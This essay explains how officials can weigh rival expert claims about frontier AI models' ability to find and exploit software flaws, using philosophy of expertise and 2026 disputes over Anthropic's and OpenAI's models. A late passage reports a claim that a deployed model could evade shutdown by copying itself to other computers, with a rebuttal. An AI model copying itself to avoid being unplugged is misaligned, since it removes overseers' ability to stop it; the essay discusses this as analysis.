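# How Policymakers Can Judge Conflicting Expert Claims About Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities

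## The dispute over AI and hardened systems

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can search software for security flaws and write programs that exploit them. Security experts, AI companies and government agencies disagree about how much this endangers well-protected computer systems. Officials who must set rules or spend money based on the answer usually can't run the tests themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe.

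### The positions in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described "a leap" in cyber skills and said AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

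Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, replied on 13 April in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. He called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points. He disputed the idea that Mythos Preview was special, pointing out that a security company, Aisle, had replicated Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. But he had no doubt that the danger was coming. He said that the new models wrote effective exploits without human involvement, and that the people who were panicking were "correct about the problem", even if nobody could predict the timing.

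Other outsiders held views between these positions. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restricted release in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, said in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* that many of his fellow professors saw "pretty much more of the same". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the model "a big deal" but described his own view as far from apocalyptic.

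Two announcements later in the year made the dispute more important. In September, the AI company OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

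### Vulnerabilities, exploits and uplift

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could abuse, and an exploit is a working method of abusing it. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, describes a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a software library that handles video for many other products. An attacker can build a video frame with so many slices that the software mistakes a real slice for its own "nothing here" marker, writes outside its proper memory and crashes. The researchers thought it would be hard to use this flaw to do anything worse than cause a crash. In FreeBSD, an operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and also wrote the exploit, which gave a stranger on the internet complete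 control of a server.

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. Once the developer publishes a fix, the vulnerability is called an N-day, and machines remain open to attack until their owners install the fix. The time between the fix's release and its installation is the "patch gap". *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes N-days as in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch shows an attacker where to look.

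A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can try attacks and measure them. AISI has typically built its ranges as chains of machines, services and flaws that an attacker must work through in order.

Uplift is the increase in what an attacker can achieve with an AI model compared with the tools already available. A model's success alone therefore doesn't measure it. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and woke up to a complete, working one. This suggests uplift, but measuring it would also require similar engineers to attempt the same task with older tools. The journalist Zeljka Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that AISI's December test also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

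### Hardened is different from defended

A hardened system is one whose owners have made it difficult to attack by patching known flaws and restricting settings and access rights. An actively defended system has people or automated tools that watch it and respond to attacks in progress. A system can be hardened without being actively defended.

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that all the exploits they discussed worked "on the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled". The same month, AISI, which had tested the same model, wrote in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack "well-defended systems". Both statements can be true because they refer to different kinds of defence. The defences that Anthropic's researchers describe are part of the software. For example, the core of the Linux operating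 system loads at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can write to memory does not know what the write will hit. AISI was referring to whole networks, and its ranges at the time had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy, the network in the December test, was much better protected and ran automated protection on its machines, but Zorz notes that it still had no security team or incident response.

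OpenAI's definition of "Critical" depends heavily on the word "hardened". A model qualifies if it can, "without human intervention", find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only "a high level desired goal". OpenAI sets no measure for "hardened" or "many" in its announcement, and its paraphrase of the first condition for general readers, "well-protected systems", is no more exact. Neither condition mentions a defender who responds. A model could therefore earn the rating by defeating the built-in protections of browsers and operating systems in a test environment, while an official reading the word "Critical" might assume it can defeat a bank with a security team on duty.

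### Five claims in one sentence

"AI threatens hardened systems" can mean any of the following:

1. Models find unknown flaws in hardened software.
2. Models turn flaws into working exploits.
3. Models carry an intrusion through a hardened network, from a first foothold to control.
4. Models do this against defenders who notice and respond.
5. Attackers gain enough access to the models, and enough advantage from them, for losses to rise.

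A model that can beat responding defenders can presumably also beat a network where nobody responds. Apart from that case, evidence for one item does little to establish another.

Anthropic's own results show that a model can find flaws without being able to exploit them. Mythos Preview found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, many of which an attacker could trigger from another machine. After several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of these, because Linux has several layers of defence. Its successful Linux exploits were for an attacker who already has an ordinary account on the machine. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reviewed the public evidence in June, also separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It reports a clear jump in writing exploits but is less certain about finding flaws, since the partners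 had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the components of an attack and then join those into a complete one.

An intrusion may not require a previously unknown flaw, or zero-day. Many attackers log in with stolen passwords. According to a figure cited in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, 82 per cent of intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malicious software. An AI agent that is good at moving through a network with valid credentials could be dangerous even if it never found a zero-day.

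Losses are the measure least closely tied to AI's ability to breach hardened systems. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned on 3 November that attackers could now discover and exploit long-tolerated flaws "at a scale that was once unimaginable". Yet the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Losses could also climb for reasons that have little to do with hardened systems. CSIS accepts that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days, but argues that the threat policymakers should worry about for now is AI making familiar attacks faster and cheaper.

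### Apparent contradictions

David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, and Anthropic disagreed less than they seemed to, because they were addressing different questions. Anthropic's "leap" was in what Mythos can find and exploit. Lindner was talking about why organisations get hurt: they leave flaws unrepaired, and criminals trick their staff. "We've never had a problem finding vulnerabilities," he told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, adding that companies have a pile of known flaws that they don't fix. He didn't think the model "really changes anything", though he allowed that it might find a great many problems.

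Sorting the statements this way shows where the experts still disagree. If Anthropic is right that exploits have become easy to produce, then the unfixed flaws Lindner describes are more dangerous than they were, and his observation counts against his conclusion. An official could usefully ask him about that, but asking whether AI is good at finding bugs would not settle the dispute.

The NCSC produced a similar pair of statements on its own within eight days. On 24 November, it described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that the weaknesses were old and that the attackers' tools offered "no new capability" (Alexander Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). On 1 December, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because in November the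 agency was describing what attackers were doing, often with cheap open models, and in December what the strongest models could do in a test with their safeguards off.

Some commentators don't distinguish between finding and exploiting software flaws and breaking into defended networks. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quotes the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who concluded from the April announcement that wide release of such a tool would give every criminal, terrorist group and country "the ability to hack any major infrastructure system". Anthropic had reported flaws and exploits in software. For Friedman's conclusion to hold, the models would also have to get through entire networks and past the people guarding them, and the announcement included no test of either ability.

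### What hangs on the answer

The first decision is how far to limit a model's release. Companies have already acted on their own ratings. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and that it was pausing internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Two days before the release, it had said that only a small group of testers would at first use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. A government deciding whether to demand such limits most needs to know how much uplift the model provides. If older public models can do the same work, as Schneier argued they can for finding flaws, holding back one model gains little time.

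Patching deadlines depend on how fast an attacker can turn a published flaw into an exploit. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Anthropic's research put that time at hours, down from weeks. A fourteen-day deadline for installing a fix, for example, made sense under the old figure but makes much less sense under the new one, even if no model ever finds a zero-day. The NCSC's advice of 1 December, as summarised in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), was to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours.

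NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) called for urgent investment in resilience, but what to buy depends on which of the five claims is true. If models get through hardened networks but fail against defenders who respond, monitoring and incident teams are very valuable. If the losses come from a greater number of ordinary attacks, it may be better to buy what CSIS recommends, such as stronger login checks and networks divided so that one stolen account does not open everything.

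An official can't simply check the claims, because Mythos Preview was available only to chosen organisations. Even prominent critics had to argue without access. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say" but admitted that he had not been able to try it. Much of the evidence was secret for a good reason. Over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers exploit them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, of documents that they promised to release within 135 days of reporting each flaw. Once a document is released, anyone can use its hash to confirm that Anthropic held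 it in April. Until then the hash reveals nothing about the contents, and an official may have to decide before the release.

Full disclosure would not have solved the problem either. Anthropic's researchers spent several days verifying and writing up two of the model's Linux exploits. They were very confident that the exploits worked, because running them gave full control of the machine. But they were not specialists in that part of Linux, and said they would be surprised if their explanation was right in every detail. An official with a briefing paper is much less able to judge such an explanation than they were. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this the novice/two-expert problem, in which a layperson has to choose between rival experts without being able to judge the subject directly.

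## What an outsider can check about an expert

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* whether people who remain novices can ever have good reason to believe one expert over another. Scientists can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with their own, but a minister with two weeks to decide whether to restrict a model has no answers of their own to compare.

Goldman argued that a novice who can't share an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think they are good. He was disagreeing with the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. In one of Goldman's examples, someone sits in a parked car with closed eyes while a stranger describes the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it on looking round and seeing that the stranger is blindfolded, which takes no knowledge of cars to notice.

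### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five sources of evidence about experts: the arguments they exchange, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (people qualified to judge expertise, including those who award degrees and credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Agreement can mislead, because experts who copy one another add no new evidence. An official can examine the other four for each expert separately.

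Officials can't follow most expert arguments, but an expert's case usually includes some statements they can check. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only people with the expertise can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can tell as well. Anthropic's account of how its model got past the defences of Linux is esoteric, but a novice can see that a figure is missing from a published report. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2026) and his co-author David Lie point out such a gap. Anthropic had reported that contractors reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed with its severity rating 89 per cent of the time, but not how often the model flagged code that had nothing wrong with it. Schneier and Lie complained that the public had seen a "highlight reel". If the model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort them, so the model is less dangerous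 in unskilled hands. An official can follow that objection without knowing any programming, and can ask the company how often the model raises false alarms.

A novice who accepts a conclusion after checking the premises has what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification. Policymakers can seldom check the premises of claims about AI cyber capabilities. In indirect justification, the novice infers which expert knows more from how they argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, greater expertise may be the best explanation. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of a swarm of AI agents that could, within six to twelve months, build a network of hijacked computers capable of "taking over the entire internet". *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Ciaran Martin's reply that this was "not a credible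 warning". Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, how the network would survive or how it would escape the police. An official can't judge whether those omissions invalidate the warning but can see whether Amodei later provides the explanations.

The obvious weakness is that a good debater can look like a good expert. Thomas Grundmann's chapter, also called *Experts*, describes a German television debate in January 2019 about the health effects of nitrogen oxides from diesel cars. Dieter Köhler, a hospital director, was quick and had common sense on his side. Heinz-Erich Wichmann, an epidemiologist, argued awkwardly and cited numbers and studies. Köhler came across slightly better, although only Wichmann had researched nitrogen oxides. Grundmann concludes that skill in debate deserves no substantial weight. That seems right about speed and polish, which Goldman also distrusted.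 But it seems too strong for a question as plain as what the missing false-alarm rate is, because the official can see for themselves that nobody has answered it.

Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites research on studies of the economics of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could be innocent, if companies mostly pay for studies of drugs they already believe in. Knowing about an interest helps a novice choose between experts only when the interest is much stronger on one side. Goldman worried more about bias across a whole field, for example when researchers habitually overstate their results to outsiders because funding depends on it. Nearly everyone who speaks about AI and hacking earns a living from computer security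 or AI, so the official can't assume that the field is neutral about how serious the problem is.

Credentials have a different weakness in that they mostly show what a person could do some time ago. That matters more in this dispute than in most, because no expert's degree covers the newest models.

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence about an expert. Although a novice seems unable to judge an expert's past answers, he argued that anyone can later check some claims that only experts could judge when they were made. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something the rest of us don't. Novices can judge repairs too, since the owner of a broken air conditioner can tell whether it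 runs again.

Security claims vary widely in whether they can eventually be checked this way. When a company says it has an exploit and later publishes it, others can test the claim by running the exploit. Amodei's warning has a date, but it is about what a swarm could do, so a year without incident would not show that the swarm couldn't have done it. Officials who want to judge experts by their track records should press for claims that events could prove wrong.

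### The right kind of expert

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she gives criteria that she thinks anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web can easily apply, and tries them on global warming. The first criterion is expertise, which she ranks from laypeople through science graduates and researchers in other fields to people who publish in the field, and finally those who lead it. The second is honesty, which a layperson can judge by looking for conflicts of interest, plagiarism, and a habit of misrepresenting opponents. The third, epistemic responsibility, covers whether experts answer objections, share their data, submit to peer review, and tell their colleagues about a result before they tell the press. The last is whether there is a consensus among experts who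 pass the other tests.

The ladder suits climate science, which has journals, citations and senior figures whom everyone can identify. In the AI dispute, Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI publish on their own websites, and Schneier publishes much of his commentary on his blog. Penalising experts for going to the public first would therefore count against nearly all of them. How experts respond to objections is a better test. On 13 April, Schneier claimed without qualification that Aisle had replicated Anthropic's findings. A reader commented the same day that, as he understood it, Aisle had told its small models exactly where to look, and that such models often report flaws in code that is already repaired. Four days later, in the essay with Lie, Schneier limited the claim to "many of Anthropic's published anecdotes" and mentioned the problem of false alarms in repaired code. An official can see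 from the two dated web pages that he narrowed his claim in public within a week, whether or not the comment prompted him to.

Other philosophers doubt that laypeople can do much of this without help. *Second-order assessment of scientific expert claims* uses a suspended Ebola vaccine trial in Ghana to show how hard it can be, and proposes that experts help by making themselves easier to assess. An AI company could start by publishing the false-alarm rate.

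Anderson's ladder also treats expertise as a single quantity. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with practitioners without being able to do it. People gain interactional expertise by spending a long time with practitioners. Collins had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, and in a test, physicists could not reliably tell his answers from a colleague's. An interactional expert can be a very good guide to what practitioners think and where they disagree. But someone who talks fluently about exploits may never have written one, so an official should ask whether they have.

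Experts also pass judgement on questions outside their own field, which the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls "epistemic trespassing". Their skills sometimes carry over, but they are usually less reliable than the people who work in that field. A single article can move in and out of its author's field several times. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) writes as a security specialist when he says that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses. In the same list of points, he argues that limiting the spread of AI capabilities would take more cooperation between the United States and China than the two have managed over Taiwan, Iran or climate change. He may be right, but that is a judgement about diplomacy, and his knowledge of malware doesn't make it more credible.

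Even in their own field, people can have decades of experience and little skill. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had studied the errors of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied its successes among firefighters and others, had long disagreed about it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that experience produces skill only when the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens and the person has had long practice with feedback good enough to learn from. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds. They also noted that professionals can be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others.

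People who write exploits get excellent feedback, because they can see, often within seconds, whether they have taken control of the target machine. People who investigate break-ins get slower feedback, and only on the intrusions that somebody noticed. Experts get little useful feedback on the claim that losses will rise once attackers get a certain model, because few such models have come out, each differs from the last, and nobody sees what would have happened without it. An excellent exploit writer might therefore have no more practice at judging that claim than the official does.

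### Reasons to give up

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a subject a cognitive island if only an expert in it can recognise another expert. Outsiders have no test they can use, and no neighbouring subject can supply one. Judgement of art may well be an island, but bridge-building is not, because anyone can see a bridge fall. People who start with slightly bad judgement about an island subject choose slightly bad advisers, who make their judgement worse, and they have no way to notice. Nguyen thinks it is possible to find good advice on such subjects, but that the search is much riskier than it looks.

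*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy 2024) goes further and argues that in a lasting dispute, each of Goldman's tests requires the very expertise that the novice lacks. A novice watching a debate can tell which rebuttals are smooth, but not which are sound. Each side accuses the other of having biasing interests, and it takes knowledge of the field to judge whose funding distorts more. Even a track record needs interpreting. If a mechanic's new brake pads work well, that shows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed them. (Similarly, a customer whose security firm finds and repairs a hundred flaws may still not know whether the repairs were needed.) Levy considers a novice who uses the tests to settle such a dispute at least as unreliable as Ballantyne's trespassing expert.

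He accepts that people do use credentials, interests and similar signs, and often reach the truth that way. But he thinks they are extending trust they already have, as when somebody who trusts universities trusts a professor. Climate sceptics check credentials too, but they end up with the wrong people because they started from the wrong institutions. He says the only correct advice is to "trust well", and admits this may not be very useful.

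Levy is right about much of this. Officials in London who rely on AISI mostly trust it because it belongs to their own government, and they can't judge whether its simulated network resembles a real bank's. But two features of the cyber dispute make it more tractable than his examples.

The dispute over Mythos Preview began only in April 2026, so some of Goldman's tests have not had time to work. Evidence that was secret at the time becomes public as developers repair the flaws. Levy remarks that if a track record could settle a dispute, people would already have used it. That is a fair point about climate change or evolution, where the arguments have gone on for decades and some participants set out to deceive, but less so about a dispute this new.

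Governments also have powers that Levy's ordinary citizen lacks. Goldman remarks that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up an expert witness's record. A ministry can look up the record, pay for a second opinion, ask for unpublished figures, or make disclosure a condition of selling to the state. Levy concedes that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one. Rather than train novices, he would prefer to reform the environment in which people judge, so that visible signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability. Schneier and Lie make a similar proposal when they call for independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures.

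Nguyen's distinction helps show where the sceptics' case is strongest. Exploit writing is not what he calls an island, a field where outsiders can't check expertise, because people who can't read the code can still see a stranger take control of a computer. Whether AI would get past the security team of a well-run company is harder for outsiders to check, since companies rarely publish their failures and the people best able to interpret them work in the security industry.

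Huang's *Track Records* raises a separate objection, to track records themselves. It simulates a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises their estimate, some more accurately than others. They can all see each other's complete forecasting records, in which forecasts closer to the result score higher. A forecast of 30 per cent heads scores 0.91 if the coin lands tails and 0.51 if it lands heads. In the basic version, the scientists learn only from their own tosses. In the other version, they also move, to varying degrees, toward the average opinion of the colleagues with the best records.

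Listening to the colleagues with the best records made the community less accurate, and it made the most consulted scientists a much poorer guide to who was right. Some of the early leaders had merely been lucky, and the other scientists moved towards their views. Soon everyone's opinions were so similar that it was hard to tell good scientists from bad ones by their records.

This result applies to short records and to experts who follow one another. When Huang's scientists waited until the fifty-first toss before consulting anyone, their accuracy improved greatly. When they ignored one another entirely, standing became a strong guide to accuracy. So an official has no reason to disregard a long record of independent forecasts. But hardly anyone in the AI dispute has one. A commentator who was right about Mythos Preview has a record of roughly one forecast, and may have been repeating someone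 else's guess.

### The speakers compared

Goldman's blindfolded stranger shows why access to information matters, although his list doesn't include it as a separate item. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) compares the list with the psychologist Hugo Mercier's account of how people judge what others tell them. The two overlap heavily, but Mercier's includes whether the source had access to the relevant information. The table adds that question to those about interest and feedback. Its last column lists statements that the speaker had some reason not to make.

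| Speakers | Access to the strongest models | What they stand to gain | Feedback on their claims | Against their interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Full | Sales, investment, influence over rules | Fast for exploits, slow for real attacks | Anthropic's admission that Mythos Preview failed to exploit Linux kernel flaws from another machine |
| AISI | By arrangement with the companies | Standing, budget, continued access | Fast, within its own simulated networks | In April, that it could not "say for sure" about well-defended systems |
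| NCSC | Through government testing | Avoiding blame for a threat it missed | Real incidents, if someone detects them | In November, that attackers' tools offered "no new capability" |
| Security vendors | Some, as Anthropic's partners | Sales of protection | Their customers' incidents | Hard to identify |
| Independent researchers | Often none | Readers and reputation | Little | Schneier's agreement that the danger is real |
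| Software maintainers | Some | A good name for their software, fewer useless reports | Fast and definite, for one project | Admitting serious flaws in their own code |

The companies know the most and have the most to gain, so their admissions are worth looking for. The technical account of the successes also includes the failure with Linux. A pure advertisement would have left that out, so its inclusion is a reason to take the rest of the account more seriously.

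The government bodies have interests too, although they have no product to sell. AISI depends on the companies' cooperation. Gwern's *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*, a list of writings about the model, includes a press profile whose title describes the institute as staffed by alumni of OpenAI and Google. Such people know how to test a model, but they may share their former colleagues' assumptions about which tests matter, and an outsider would find that hard to detect. The NCSC has an incentive to warn, since people will forgive a false alarm sooner than a missed attack. This makes its November statement that it saw no new capability more persuasive.

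It is often hard to tell whether a vendor gains more from alarm or from reassurance. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks have a reason to welcome alarm because they sell protection against attacks. Both belong to the coalition that Anthropic backed with $100 million in credits for using its models, according to *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026). Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a vice president at the security company SentinelOne, played down the threat, telling Johnson that people were using cybersecurity "as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". That was not clearly against his company's interest, because he was also urging businesses to harden their systems further, and SentinelOne sells products for that. Aisle sells its own system for finding flaws, so it gains if buyers decide that the choice of model matters little. These interests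 don't make any of the vendors wrong, but they do mean that an official can't simply discount vendors' alarm and accept their reassurance.

Independent researchers such as Schneier had no access to Mythos Preview in April. This weakens anything they said about what the model could do, but not a complaint about missing evidence, which requires only reading the announcement. Officials also need to check whether an expert is independent. Saxe argues that American companies should release more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and his article mentions no employer or financial stake. He helped develop CyberSecEval, a set of security tests from Meta, which has released open-weight models. That doesn't refute his argument, and he may no longer have anything to gain, but an official would want to ask. He also concedes points that hurt his case, including that stronger American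 open models could give attackers more capability out of sight.

Maintainers, who look after a piece of software and decide what goes into it, come closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. They know the code, have seen years of reports, and soon learn whether a new one is real. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has published an account of what Mythos found there. Maintainers can say whether a model finds genuine flaws in their project, but they have no special knowledge of whether it could take over a company's network.

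### When a company warns about its own product

Anthropic called its model dangerous and then declined to sell it to the general public. Schneier had dismissed the announcement as public relations, but in his essay with Lie he agreed that holding the model back was "evidence of seriousness". The reasoning is that anyone can call a model dangerous, but this decision cost Anthropic money and invited regulation. Regulation did come in June, when the White House used export controls to shut down two newer Anthropic models, as the newsletter *AI #173* recounts.

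The reply is that the warning is also advertising, because a model too dangerous to release must be a very good one. Anthropic was selling the model to selected organisations, at $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and $125 per million output tokens. Days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said that it too had a model it would not release to the public, which suggests that withholding a model was a bearable sacrifice. Critics made the same accusation in June, when Anthropic called for the industry to slow down or pause. Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin described the call as a "clever marketing trick" in the Irish Examiner's *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'*. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier, at a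 valuation approaching $1 trillion.

The size of the company's financial loss, which both sides are arguing about, doesn't settle how much its warning proves. A loss is evidence for a claim only if it would have been harder to bear had the claim been false. Lost sales don't meet that condition. A company with a superb model gives up more revenue by withholding it than a company with a mediocre one, so a company that was bluffing would lose less.

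Exposure to checking does meet it. Anthropic gave the model to Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, among others. Google sells rival models, and all four have engineers who would soon have noticed if it didn't work. Partners also don't always protect Anthropic. *AI #173* reports that Amazon told the government about the weakness in a later model's safeguards that led to the June shutdown. The hashes Anthropic published also expose it to checking, because they commit the company to documents that others will eventually read. Such steps are much riskier for a company that is bluffing than for an honest one, so they make it likely that the claims about finding and exploiting software flaws were broadly true. They give much less support to claims about defended networks. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic said it expected the partners' work to include penetration testing (authorised attacks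 that look for a system's weaknesses), but it had announced no result against a defended network for them to confirm or refute.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose author discloses being engaged to an Anthropic employee, describes how the company accidentally revealed the model two weeks early, along with the company's warning about it. The leaked text was a draft blog post written for the public, so it is weak evidence of the company's real opinion. A leak of what the staff told one another might have been more useful, since people have less reason to exaggerate in private.

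Some employees also take a greater personal risk than others when they give warnings. More than 1,100 people at AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Since the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, a junior colleague probably risked little by joining them. Jacob Coxon gave up more by resigning from Anthropic over safety.

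A resignation is good evidence that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be mistaken. Coxon told CBS News that humans could not "unplug" a frontier model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Johnson reports that Matt Tait, who used to work in information security at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, answered that there was "zero chance" of this for Anthropic's most capable models. According to Tait, they need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist essentially only in data centres. An official can check this by asking the companies that run data centres what hardware such a model requires and how many sites have it. If Tait is right about the hardware, the model could not copy itself to thousands of ordinary computers, but it might still copy itself to somebody else's data centre.

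## How much agreement among experts should count

An official who can't decide between two experts can look at how many others take each side. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of five countries jointly warned about frontier AI. Two months earlier, several well-known commentators had called the alarm over Mythos Preview overblown. Either group sounds more convincing than one person would, but how much more weight it deserves depends on how its members came to agree.

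### Why a repeater adds nothing

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more by polling the followers, even though they are as reliable as he is. Likewise, hearing a rumour from a fourth person doesn't make it more credible if all four picked it up uncritically from the same place.

Goldman supports this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. So when a second expert agrees with a first, the novice should compare how likely the second would be to agree if the first were right with how likely the second would be to agree if the first were wrong. If the two probabilities are equal, the second opinion adds no evidence, and Goldman calls its holder a "non-discriminating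 reflector" of the first expert. This applies even to someone who agrees with the first expert only 40 per cent of the time, if they agree just as often when the first is wrong as when the first is right.

A second expert's agreement can add evidence even if the two experts have talked, as long as the second had a chance of catching a mistake. The second expert might run a separate experiment, or might start from the first expert's reasons, think of objections the first never considered, and find that those objections fail.

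The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no link between two experts may assume there is none. Goldman disagreed, because a third person has so often influenced both experts.

### A worked example

Suppose an official thinks a claim about a model has a 20 per cent chance of being true. Each expert affirms a true claim 80 per cent of the time and a false one 20 per cent of the time, and otherwise denies it. Out of 1,000 such claims, 200 are true and 800 are false. The first expert affirms 160 of the true ones and 160 of the false ones. Half of the claims the first expert affirms are therefore true, so an affirmation raises the official's probability from 20 to 50 per cent.

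The table shows how many of those 320 claims a second expert would also affirm.

| Second expert | Affirms, of the 160 true claims | Affirms, of the 160 false claims | Probability after both affirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 128 (80%) | 32 (20%) | 128 out of 160, or 80% |
| Always repeats the first | 160 (100%) | 160 (100%) | 160 out of 320, or 50% |
| Repeats half the time, otherwise judges independently | 144 (90%) | 96 (60%) | 144 out of 240, or 60% |

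In the last row, 90 per cent is the average of 100 and 80, and 60 per cent is the average of 100 and 20. It would take between three and four of these half-repeaters, each copying only the first expert, to count as much as one independent expert.

The side with more experts can be less likely to be right. Suppose nine others only repeat the first expert's claim, and two independent experts deny it. The count is ten to two in favour, but the probability that the claim is true falls to about 6 per cent. Goldman gives the example of creationism. He would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their leaders.

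### Followers who choose well

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general. In their survey of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt explain his case with an example about weather forecasts. People who repeat a local meteorologist's forecast may know nothing about the weather but a good deal about the meteorologist's record, so their agreement is evidence to a newcomer that the meteorologist deserves trust. Coady thinks Goldman wrongly treated the probabilities as fixed, when they measure what it is rational for the novice to believe and can change as the novice learns more about the expert.

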